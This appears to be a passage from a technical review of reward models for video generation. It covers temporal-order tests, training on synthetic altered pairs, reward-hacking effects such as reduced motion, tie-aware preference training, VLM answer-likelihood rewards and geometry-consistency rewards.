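| Weaker generator, same first frame | 73.6 | 76.3 | 69.6 | 98 |
| Weaker generator | 77.9 | 89.6 | 85.5 | 98 |
| Weakest generator | 64.9 | 81.6 | 76.0 | 100 |

The nine rewards separate strong generators from weak ones well but are poor at detecting when a clip is out of order. Six score at or below chance on reordered clips. PickScore, an image reward that scores each frame separately, still has the second-highest average of the nine, which indicates how little the others use temporal information. Rankings on five existing benchmarks don't predict which rewards do well on reordered clips.

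The reordering test may partly measure whether a viewer notices abrupt cuts. Rearranging six segments can create up to five of them, and a viewer can spot a cut without working out what should have happened first, which may partly explain people's perfect score. This makes the rewards' failure look worse, since they miss an obvious flaw, but passing the test also wouldn't prove that a reward can judge the order of events.

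### Training on the altered pairs

Altered pairs need no human labels, so Li and colleagues made another 160,000 for training. They trained one reward, IsoVRM-Q2, on these pairs alone, starting from the same VLM as VideoReward. They trained another, IsoVRM-VR, on the same pairs but started from VideoReward itself, which had already been trained on human data. They then used each reward to fine-tune the generator Wan2.2-TI2V-5B.

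The first four rows show how often each reward agreed with human preferences, and the last two describe the fine-tuned generators. VBench-2.0 appears twice because it provides both human preferences between videos and automated scores for generators.

| | VideoReward | Altered pairs only | Human data and altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 73.2 | 71.5 | 73.3 |
| GenAI-Bench | 69.9 | 67.9 | 68.2 |
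| VBench-2.0 preferences | 56.3 | 60.1 | 63.5 |
| MJ-Bench-Video | 66.4 | 61.2 | 69.0 |
| Generator's VBench-2.0 score (47.3 before training) | 49.0 | 49.8 | 51.5 |
| Share of human comparisons the generator won | 43.3 | 55.4 | 51.2 |

A reward trained on the altered pairs, without any human preference labels, scores at most about five points below VideoReward on three benchmarks and beats it on the fourth. Adding the pairs to human data clearly improves results on two benchmarks, makes no difference on one and lowers the score on GenAI-Bench by 1.7 points.

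The generator results are less certain. People compared videos for only 80 prompts, and the generators trained with the new rewards beat the one trained with VideoReward 56% and 57% of the time. Chance could move such a rate by six points or more. On VBench-2.0, the generator trained with IsoVRM-VR scores higher than the one trained with VideoReward, but only because of one of the eighteen categories, consistency between viewpoints. Without that category, it scores lower.

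Training with the two new rewards didn't make the generators better at ordering events. The rewards identified reordered clips 85% and 90% of the time on unseen prompts. But on VBench-2.0's test of whether motions happen in the requested order, the original generator scored 19.9, and the ones trained with these rewards scored 17.7 and 13.8. This would be expected if the rewards detect cuts rather than the order of events, since the original generator presumably makes few cuts.

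### What steering exploits in video

A video generator can avoid mistakes in motion by producing less of it. Li and colleagues' generator scored 15.7 for following requested camera movements before training with VideoReward and 7.4 after. Zhai and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty adds to the problem, because the generator avoids penalties by producing cautious motion. They propose a Wasserstein penalty instead, but their tests don't show that it increases motion. Videos scored 36.48 for amount of motion with the Wasserstein penalty and 36.50 with the KL penalty.

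Steering can also weaken the match between a video and its prompt, as it does with images. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a Wan2.2 generator for visual quality alone. When they used VideoReward, the image quality score rose from 0.640 to 0.648, but the prompt match score fell from 0.428 to 0.392. Their own rubric reward raised both scores, to 0.653 for image quality and 0.446 for prompt match.

Liu and colleagues derived a version of direct preference optimisation for flow matching in which the KL weight, β(1 − t)², falls to zero for the noisiest videos. Training with this weight led to reward hacking and visible artefacts, and a constant weight worked better.

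Lian and colleagues blame the Bradley–Terry loss, which pushes the scores of passing videos above those of failing ones but doesn't limit how much scores differ among the passing videos. A few passing videos may score very high because of an irrelevant feature, which the generator then learns to produce. The team doesn't identify particular features.

To fix this, they add 150,000 pairs in which both videos passed and count each pair as half a vote for each video, as PickScore's training does with ties. This pulls the scores of passing videos together. Suppose four videos for one prompt score 6, 2, 2 and −2, and the last is a failure. Their group-relative advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so the generator mainly learns to copy the first video. If training on ties lowers the first score to 2.4, the advantages become 0.72, 0.50, 0.50 and −1.72, and the generator mainly learns to avoid the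 failure. But in a group where every video passes, dividing by the standard deviation would enlarge the small differences again.

The team fine-tuned HunyuanVideo with several rewards. "Human fidelity" is a VBench-2.0 score for anatomy, clothing and identity. The last column is VideoReward's motion score.

| Reward used for training | Accuracy of the reward | Human fidelity | Motion score |
|---|---|---|---|
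| None | | 0.843 | −0.10 |
| VideoReward's motion score | | 0.870 | 0.16 |
| SoliReward without ties | 77.6 | 0.869 | 0.17 |
| SoliReward with ties among passes and among failures | 77.8 | 0.870 | 0.07 |
| SoliReward with ties among passes only | 78.3 | 0.900 | 0.33 |

Treating two passing videos as a tie barely changes the reward's accuracy but makes the reward much better for training. Treating two failures as a tie doesn't help, which makes sense because one failure can be far worse than another. Most of the gain in human fidelity comes from people keeping the same identity throughout the video, a score that rose from 0.786 to 0.860, while the anatomy score hardly changes. All these scores come from AI models. Training with SoliReward raised VideoReward's motion score more than training directly on that score did, which is a little strange.

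Whether two passing videos should count as tied also depends on the quality being judged. Two videos without deformities may be equally good in that respect, but if two videos pass on beauty, one may still be more beautiful, and a tie would discard that difference. Lian and colleagues recommend checking whether passing videos are equally good on each quality before adding ties.

### Scoring a VLM's answers about a video

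*PromptEcho* left video to future work. Two methods from 2026 resemble its prompt-likelihood reward, but they score answers to questions about the video instead of the prompt.

In the simplest version, the reward is the log-probability of a frozen VLM answering "Yes" when asked whether the video matches the prompt. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) uses several questions about content, physics and visual quality. Each question has a prewritten reference answer consisting of "Yes" and an explanation. The reward is the average log-probability of the tokens in these answers, computed the same way as prompt likelihood.

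For physics and visual quality, the VLM also receives a real video with the same caption for comparison. The method requires captioned real videos (the team used 5,077) but no votes. It updates the generator by differentiating the reward through the VLM and the last few denoising steps.

The explanations dominate this average. Suppose an answer has one "Yes" token and 100 tokens of explanation. The reward drops by 0.02 if the probability of "Yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.1, but by 0.05 if the log-probability of each explanation token falls by just 0.05 nats. The explanations give the generator more detailed feedback, but a video can also lose reward for fitting the explanation's wording poorly, even when the correct answer is still "Yes".

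Fine-tuning the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1 this way raised its VBench-2.0 score from 53.0 to 55.4, compared with 53.6 after training with VideoReward.

*Token-Level Video Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reward but does not send its gradient into the generator. A VLM scores five yes-or-no checks per prompt by the log-probability of their reference answers, and the average determines each video's group-relative advantage. The method uses the gradient only to weight the update, giving more weight to parts of the video where a small change would strongly affect an answer's probability. If the question is whether someone wears sunglasses, most of the update should go to the face.

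The experiments separate the reward from the map. The table shows VBench-2.0 scores for HunyuanVideo-1.5, which scored 54.1 before training.

| Reward | Same weight everywhere | Weighted by the reward's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 54.2 | 55.5 |
| VideoScore2 | 54.7 | 56.0 |
| UnifiedReward2 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| Answer likelihood from Qwen3.5-9B | 54.5 | 57.7 |

With equal weights, answer likelihood does no better than rewards trained on human judgments. It does better only when its gradient also directs the update, perhaps because each question is about something specific that the gradient can locate. A map from a general vision network, unrelated to the reward, reached 55.5.

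Eight people also compared videos for 200 prompts, judging only how well each video matched its prompt. They preferred the weighted version in 36% of comparisons and the unweighted version in 23%, and called the rest ties.

### Geometry, camera paths and first frames

Some conditions concern the scene rather than the words. If a camera moves through a room, all the frames should fit one three-dimensional room. Park, Go and colleagues (2025), in *SteerX*, turn this requirement into a reward in three steps:

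1. A reconstruction network estimates the scene and the camera positions from the frames.
2. The method projects the reconstructed scene back into the views of the frames.
3. It compares image features of the projection with those of the actual frames, using cosine similarity.

For scenes with moving objects, one video reward reconstructs the background from half the frames and compares the reconstruction with the other half. This gives a similarity score rather than a log-likelihood, so there is no natural choice for how strongly to weight the reward.

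The team steers with Feynman–Kac resampling, using four particles and λ = 10. On HunyuanVideo, the geometry score rose from 0.911 to 0.931 with best-of-4 and to 0.964 with resampling. Checking early in generation worked best, because the camera path is mostly settled by then. At λ = 10, scoring 0.05 higher multiplies a particle's weight by only 1.6, so selection favors higher-scoring particles much less strongly than it does with ImageReward at the same λ.

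A motionless video can score well on a geometry reward because it is perfectly consistent. Best-of-4 may have slightly favored videos with less motion on CogVideoX, which animates a given image. The geometry score rose from 0.880 to 0.901, but the motion score fell from 0.158 to 0.143. With resampling, geometry reached 0.909 and motion rose to 0.170, so the improvement in geometry didn't come from reducing motion at this strength.

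A given first frame is closer to the measurements in photographic restoration. If the frame has Gaussian noise of known variance s², the same squared-error reward is a true log-likelihood. However, this reward depends only on the first frame. A video that matches that frame and then cuts to another scene still gets the maximum reward, and only the base model makes such a video unlikely.

Camera and object paths are harder to score because they have to be estimated from the video. *Video Generation Models* describes AR-Drag, whose reward evaluates motion paths. The squared distance between the requested and estimated paths would be a log-likelihood only if the estimator's errors were Gaussian with a known variance. Otherwise it is a useful score, but someone has to tune its strength.

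| Condition | Reward | Log-likelihood? |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to a question about the video | log p("Yes") | Yes, of the answer |
| Reference answers (*Diffusion-DRF*, Wang and colleagues) | Average log-probability per token | Yes, of the answers, but rescaled by length |
| First frame with known noise | Squared pixel error / (2s²), negated | Yes |
| Camera or object path | Negative squared distance from the estimated path | Only if the estimator's errors are Gaussian with known variance |
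| Consistent geometry (*SteerX*) | Feature similarity | No |

### Costlier votes and a shared weakness

The case for rewards that don't need human votes is stronger for video. VideoReward needed three judgments on each of 182,000 pairs, while Wang and colleagues needed only a frozen VLM and some questions. Their method still depends on a good enough VLM. With the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 as the scorer, their generator ended at 51.9 on VBench-2.0, below where it started. The 4-billion and 9-billion versions brought it to 56.0 and 57.7.

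Avoiding human votes doesn't solve the problem of temporal order. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B, which were not trained as video reward models, for scores, they identified reordered clips only 59% and 57% of the time. Giving them more frames lowered their accuracy by about six percentage points. VideoReward's accuracy improved with more frames, but only to 66%.

Under the tilt formula, steering with a reward that gives a clip and its reordered copy the same score leaves their relative odds as they were in the base model. This is fine for most prompts, because the base model rarely scrambles a clip. It becomes a problem when the prompt specifies an order, such as "she closes the umbrella and then opens the door". If the base model often reverses the order, the reward can't correct it at any strength, whether the reward came from votes or from a likelihood.

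Before training, developers can check whether a likelihood reward depends on the order of events. They need pairs of videos that show the same two events in opposite orders, preferably without cuts, and a prompt that specifies one order. Because the prompt is the same for both videos, the language prior cancels in the difference between their scores. If log p(c|x) hardly differs between the two videos, the VLM isn't using the order.
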